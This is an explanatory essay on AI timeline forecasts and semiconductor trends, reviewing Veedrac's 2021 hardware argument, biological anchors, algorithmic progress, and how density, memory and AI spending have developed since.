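The second half of the dilemma is stronger, but a forecaster with no favourite anchor can still spread their probability over many orders of magnitude of compute and ask how quickly developers will pass through them. The chance of success is then highest in years when compute grows fastest, and falls if growth stalls. Holden Karnofsky gave a similar defence of Cotra's method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard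 but still found the method useful for setting rough limits.

### What $10 billion would buy

Veedrac's argument about the 2020s was better supported. Veedrac imagined a $10 billion investment in training one model. A leading-edge wafer cost around $20,000, so $2 billion would buy 100,000 of them, each used as a single processor like those made by Cerebras. The other $8 billion would pay for the remaining parts, bringing the total to about $100,000 per machine. Cerebras charged far more, which Veedrac attributed to low production volumes.

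As a check, Veedrac compared this with Aurora, a planned American supercomputer with about 50,000 large GPUs and an estimated price of $500 million. At that price per GPU, $10 billion would buy a million GPUs. Cerebras had also discussed training a model with 100 trillion parameters in a year on 1,000 of its machines, if nine tenths of the connections could be left out. Veedrac's hypothetical buyer would have 100 times as many machines.

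Veedrac says a single $12 billion fab could make the wafers in half a month. That is probably too fast, since the fab would then have sales of $48 billion a year, four times what it cost to build. A longer wait for delivery wouldn't change the argument, but it suggests that several such buyers at once would strain the supply.

Branwen put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, so a $10 billion budget would be 2,000 times as large. Six years of chip progress at Cotra's rate would provide only about five times as much compute per dollar. On the curve that GPT-3 followed, five times the compute lowers the loss by 8%, and 2,000 times lowers it by 31%. Chip progress alone would take 27 years to provide 2,000 times the compute for the same money. *The Scaling Hypothesis* had similarly concluded in 2020 that the limiting factor was "less hardware than human", because large companies already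 had the machines and the money but didn't believe in scaling.

A jump of that size can happen only once, because another 2,000-fold increase would take the budget to $20 trillion, close to the annual output of the United States in 2021.

### The input that went wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In an imagined dialogue, the roboticist Hans Moravec explains that he has studied a graph of computing power and found the arguments for the end of Moore's law unconvincing. Yudkowsky objects that a sound hardware forecast doesn't tell anyone when AI will arrive, just as expecting a serious pandemic eventually is different from predicting that one will start in November 2019. The objection applies to any attempt to get a date out of Veedrac's essay, but Veedrac largely avoids it by declining to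 give one.

Yudkowsky also distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that if existing methods weren't going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Writing in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judged that no such shift had happened by early 2026. He thought compute had continued to drive progress fairly predictably, as Cotra expected, but that Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late an estimate.

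The main error was in algorithmic progress. Alexander relies on John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI's later data with the inputs used by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computing, but they expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 1.3-fold a year, and it grew threefold a year. They also didn't account for developers training each model for longer. Effective compute, the product of all the inputs, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of that difference.

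Davidson's model put AGI in 2043. With the corrected inputs, Crox got 2030. At a growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, a developer makes up a thousandfold shortfall in about three years. If chip price-performance stopped improving, that would take only about five months longer.

Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other input. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, in which a 2019 network needed 44 times less compute than a 2012 one to reach the same accuracy, so the compute required halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two or three years because researchers improve faster on a narrow test they can aim at directly. But even the original rate is only about 1.7-fold a year, so most of the error came from relying on image recognition. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured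 rates can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and hard ones.

### Algorithmic progress

Veedrac's essay leaves out algorithmic progress, which by current estimates has contributed far more to AI progress than chips have. Over six years, a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency multiplies the value of each operation by about 730, compared with a factor of five from cheaper hardware. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimate a higher gain of about sixfold a year, which would halve the compute needed for a given ability every four and a half months.

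Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026 with 10²⁶ operations. That is about 300 times GPT-3's compute and a hundredth of Cotra's lowest anchor. But biological anchors count operations using 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the 2026 training run would be equivalent to 7×10²⁸ of those operations. At sixfold a year, it would be equivalent to 5×10³⁰. Both figures are above the lifetime anchor and below the short-horizon one. The conversion is crude because the rate varies with the task, but it shows how a developer can enter Cotra's range with a much smaller computer than she had in mind. It also casts doubt on her limits on algorithmic progress. For the short-horizon anchor, she allowed only a hundredfold improvement by 2100, which takes a little over four years at threefold a year.

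Hardware still matters as algorithms improve, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. If chips stopped improving, algorithmic progress would probably slow too, and the five-month delay estimated above would be too short.

AI now does some of that research, a feedback loop that Davidson's model included but Cotra's 2020 model left out. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) base their forecast on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and his co-authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. With so little time left on that forecast, the relevant chips are ones manufacturers already know how to make.

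## How has the argument held up since 2021?

Around the end of 2025, Veedrac graded the 2021 essay claim by claim in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*. By then TSMC was mass-producing chips on its 2 nm process, but none had reached the market.

| Claim in 2021 | Veedrac's own grade |
|---|---|
| Transistor density has grown robustly | "Fairly solid", but missed the importance of SRAM |
| AI performance should rise with density | Hard to judge, because AI chips improved so fast for other reasons |
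| Bandwidth between chips keeps pace | Hard to judge for the same reason; targets apparently met |
| DRAM has stopped improving | It improved slowly, which was more than expected |
| Trends end suddenly, for physical reasons | Unclear |
| The industry roadmap leaves room for growth | Left to the reader |
| Stacking could add orders of magnitude | Too speculative to judge |
| Memory has great potential | Right in principle, overconfident about new technologies |
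| Training systems can get very large | Holds up, apart from the emphasis on Tesla's failed Dojo chip |
| Manufacturing could become cheaper | Hard to grade yet |
| Funding could grow enormously | "Yeah." |

Veedrac was marking Veedrac's own work, and the first grade looks generous.

### Density fell behind

The densest chip on the 2021 graph was Apple's M1, with 2²⁷ transistors per square millimetre, or about 134 million. Some copies of the retrospective drop the superscript and print "227", which is easy to misread as 227 million. The M1 has 16 billion transistors on about 120 square millimetres, which confirms the lower number. It was about 2.7 times as dense as NVIDIA's GPUs of the time. The billion transistors per square millimetre implied for 2028 would be 7.5 times as dense as the M1.

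Doubling every 2.5 years would have quadrupled density in the five years after the M1, but Veedrac found a gain of about 35%, roughly what the old trend delivered in one year. Veedrac considers the shortfall within the usual range, because the M1 was above the trend line and chips have often dropped below it shortly before a major new node. Even so, Veedrac calls it "a stark lack of progress" in the retrospective and concludes that the evidence "certainly favours Moore hitting issues". "Fairly solid" may be a fair grade for the claim about history, but it is too generous for the accompanying forecast of business as usual until about 2028.

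Much of the shortfall came from SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself. An SRAM cell normally uses six closely matched transistors, and small manufacturing differences make them harder to match as they shrink. Veedrac quotes the chip-news site WikiChip Fuse, which reported in 2023 that the cell on TSMC's revised 3 nm process was identical to the one on its 5 nm process. TSMC and Intel both promise 38 megabits per square millimetre for their next processes, just under 20% more.

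SRAM that doesn't shrink limits how much the whole chip can shrink. If SRAM fills 40% of a chip and engineers halve the area of everything else, the chip still takes up 70% of its old area, so its density rises 1.4-fold instead of doubling. Designers can leave out some of the SRAM, but then the processor has to fetch more of its data from slower memory outside the chip. Veedrac admits underrating this problem and thinks it is too early to know whether SRAM has stopped shrinking for good.

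Chips made on the 2 nm process have since gone on sale. Apple (2026) announced its first, the M6, on August 25. The A20 Pro followed in September and was the first smartphone processor on TSMC's 2 nm process, according to *Apple's A20 Pro chip puts the iPhone 18 Pro well ahead* (Triggs, 2026). Apple says the process increases transistor density, as MacRumors' *Apple Reveals M6 as First-Ever 2nm Chip* (2026) reports, but that claim doesn't specify by how much. The transistor count was still blank on November 29 in the specification table of *Apple A20 Pro Tech Specs* (Sokolovsky, 2026).

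The chip's size allows a rough check against Veedrac's trend. Schilling (2026), in *Apple A20 Pro*, reports that the chip is as large as its predecessor despite containing more, so density did rise. The dimensions listed with the photograph, 8.00 by 12.35 millimetres, give an area of 99 square millimetres. A chip that size would need about 70 billion transistors to be back on the trend six years after the M1. At the best density in the retrospective, it would hold 18 billion. Even if the 2 nm process had doubled that density, as a full node traditionally did, the A20 Pro would have only about half the transistors the trend requires.

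The IRDS roadmap has slipped as well. It used to project a half-pitch of 8 nanometres in 2028, but now projects it in 2033, followed by 7 nanometres in 2034. The roadmap attributes the delay to chipmakers having less need for finer wires, because they have found other ways to fit more in. They design circuits and manufacturing steps together and join several chips in one package. They can also move the power wiring to the back of the chip, which frees space on the front without shrinking anything.

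The new dates reminded Veedrac of extreme ultraviolet printing, which manufacturers kept postponing because they could get by with improvements to the old method. Whether the dates show a plateau or a longer supply of easy gains "seems unanswered". The 2021 estimate for 2028 is more clearly in doubt, because reaching a billion transistors per square millimetre by then would take a more than fivefold gain in about three years.

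### AI chips improved anyway

Even so, AI hardware got much faster. Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) gives the speeds of three generations of NVIDIA chips on 16-bit numbers. The A100 performs 0.3×10¹⁵ operations a second, the H100 10¹⁵, and a Blackwell package 2.5×10¹⁵, an eightfold gain in about four years. Most of the gain from the H100 to Blackwell came from putting two pieces of silicon in each package, so the overall gain per piece was closer to fourfold.

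Veedrac credits part of the speed-up to systolic arrays, which are grids of simple circuits that multiply, add and pass their results directly to adjacent circuits. This lets the chip use each number it fetches from memory in many calculations. AI developers have also moved to numbers with fewer bits, which take less circuitry to multiply and less bandwidth to move. Nesov estimates that training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones roughly doubles the operations a machine can perform.

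Training systems have grown much as Veedrac described, though in smaller steps. Processors can't make full use of fast arithmetic if data arrives slowly, so manufacturers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips, beside the processor, and the stacks have been getting taller. NVIDIA now also sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72 with fast links between them.

In 2021 Veedrac expected AI performance to follow density multiplied by clock frequency, barring major changes in chip design. Chip design has since changed in major ways, so later performance is not a fair test of the formula. AI hardware did become much faster, which was the outcome Veedrac cared about, but largely through design changes that the forecast excluded.

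Density did still help NVIDIA. One commenter on Nesov's post estimates that operations per square millimetre have grown 1.35-fold a year at constant precision, and attributes about 1.25-fold of that to transistor density and only 1.1-fold to NVIDIA's designs. GPU density could grow despite the near-standstill at the leading edge because GPUs started well behind it, and NVIDIA could adopt processes that Apple already used. This catch-up growth is limited. From 50 million transistors per square millimetre in 2021, growth of 1.25-fold a year would bring GPUs level with the densest chips in the retrospective by about 2027.

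Price-performance has improved steadily too. Nesov cites an Epoch AI estimate that it grows 1.39-fold a year after inflation, doubling about every 2.1 years, which is a little faster than Cotra assumed. As a check, Nesov compares whole systems, including buildings and networking. An H100 system costs about $45,000 for each 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a Blackwell system about $22,000. If the two are counted as two years apart, that is a 1.42-fold improvement a year. Both figures date from 2025 or earlier, before memory prices jumped.

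### Memory became the shortage

Veedrac's warning about memory proved right, and by 2026 there was a general shortage of it. The expectation that a new technology would replace DRAM has held up less well. Little has been heard of most of the candidates since 3D XPoint, a memory that Intel and Micron developed together, was discontinued.

Veedrac now admits to overestimating "how much help it is to have ten prospective solutions to one problem". If ten technologies each had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time. But their chances aren't independent, because each has to beat a product that manufacturers have spent decades refining, and they face the same obstacles in doing so. Veedrac also says that new nanotechnologies have a very poor record, and that the essay accounted for this, but not enough.

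DRAM has kept improving, at around twofold a decade, and its makers plan to continue with 3D DRAM. This would build many layers of redesigned memory cells into a single piece of silicon, whereas HBM stacks finished chips of a more ordinary kind. If 3D DRAM works, it will support Veedrac's claim that memory had room to grow, although the improvement will not have come from those Veedrac expected to find it.

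In the meantime, memory is in short supply. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). The shortage has raised the prices of phones and computers, and IDC expects shipments of both to fall by about 14% in 2026 and to fall again in 2027.

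Manufacturers know how to make the memory but have too few factories, so more production lines would relieve the shortage. More factories would not, however, make a DRAM capacitor work with too little charge. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to an existing chip factory takes about two years, so such a shortage can last a while without being permanent.

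The physical slowdown does make it harder for manufacturers to meet rising demand. Suppose buyers want twice as many bits in two years. If density doubled every 2.5 years, manufacturers could meet that demand with about 15% more wafers. If it doubled once a decade, they would need about 74% more. Most of the growth would then have to come from new production lines, so a jump in AI orders can raise the price of phones.

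### The money arrived

Veedrac imagined a buyer spending $10 billion on a machine to train one model. Nesov estimates that the 100,000-chip H100 systems of 2024 cost $4 billion to $5 billion each, and that the site planned for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in 2026 will cost $22 billion to $28 billion. AI companies have therefore bought, or at least ordered, computers larger than the one Veedrac proposed.

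As far as anyone has disclosed, they haven't spent close to that much on a single training run. If a machine lasts four years, a run of three and a half months uses about 7% of its life, so the run's share of a $4.5 billion system is about $330 million. Many runs are smaller. Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders usually guess too high. On H100s, at the prices and 40% utilisation Nesov assumes, 10²⁶ operations would use up about $90 million of hardware. That excludes electricity, staff and the experiments before the final run.

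Most of the money goes into fleets of computers that companies also use to run experiments and serve customers. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* cites Bloomberg's count that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026. That is 300 times Veedrac's figure, though the two aren't strictly comparable, because the total includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some things unrelated to AI. Still, the claim about funding has held up better than any other in the essay.

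The alternative, cheaper manufacturing, has barely begun. Canon has delivered its first nanoimprint machine, which stamps a pattern onto a wafer instead of projecting it with light. Nesov thinks the cost per square millimetre of wafer probably won't fall, because wafers are becoming more complicated to make.

### What happens when spending stops growing?

Budgets can't keep growing like this. According to the same report in The Next Web, the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in. Nesov worked out what would happen if spending levelled off before AI became a transformative commercial success.

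OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s. The Abilene system would be about 160 times as fast, which is growth of 3.55-fold a year. Price-performance improves only about 1.4-fold a year, so the rest has to come from bigger budgets. On the same path, a leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov finds the 2028 figure "borderline plausible", but not the 2030 figure unless AI has become far more capable by then.

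If the $140 billion system gets built, training systems will have become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028. At a constant budget, growth falls back to 1.4-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold takes until about 2050:

ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years.

The second 2,000-fold increase would probably also add less ability, because developers will have used most of the available text by then. Nesov doesn't particularly expect this future, but couldn't rule it out. The calculation counts only raw computing, not algorithmic progress.

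Growth in computing may slow before the money runs out. A system on Nesov's path would need about 5 gigawatts in 2028, but in the discussion Nesov thought 2 gigawatts more likely, with the larger sites arriving between 2029 and 2031. Large sites take years to build. Epoch AI gives a lead time of four to five years for Meta's planned Hyperion cluster, which would use more than 1.5 gigawatts. Another commenter expected AI progress to slow later than computing does, because developers need time to make full use of the computing they already have. If growth in computing slowed sharply by 2029, the effect might not be obvious until 2031 or 2032.

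Several commenters argued that 1.4-fold a year was too pessimistic. Competition might reduce NVIDIA's profits, for example, but Nesov calculated that removing every avoidable margin would cut the cost of a system by at most 60%, which would save less than three years. One commenter made a stronger case based on the supply of chips. If production grew 1.3-fold a year and each square millimetre became 1.2 times as fast each year, available computing would grow about 1.56-fold a year. Nesov reached almost the same figure by assuming that budgets grow 1.1-fold a year as the largest companies slowly get richer, and moved the date from 2050 to 2045.

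Another reply argued instead that the slowdown could be worse than Nesov projected. It said that chips improve because manufacturers keep spending more on research, and that sales of AI chips fund a growing share of that spending. If sales stop growing, research budgets might too, and chips could then almost stop improving. Nesov answered that the 1.4-fold rate was a reference point taken from a long-lived trend, and agreed that the slowdown would be worse if that trend did not continue.

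The commenter who separated density from design still expected growth of about 1.4-fold a year until 2045. That forecast assumes that density will grow 1.1- to 1.2-fold a year, but leading-edge density grew only about 1.06-fold a year in the five years after the M1. To meet the forecast, chipmakers would have to increase density faster with the 2 nm process and its successors than they did with 3 nm. If price-performance grew only 1.2-fold a year and budgets stayed flat, the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 42 years.
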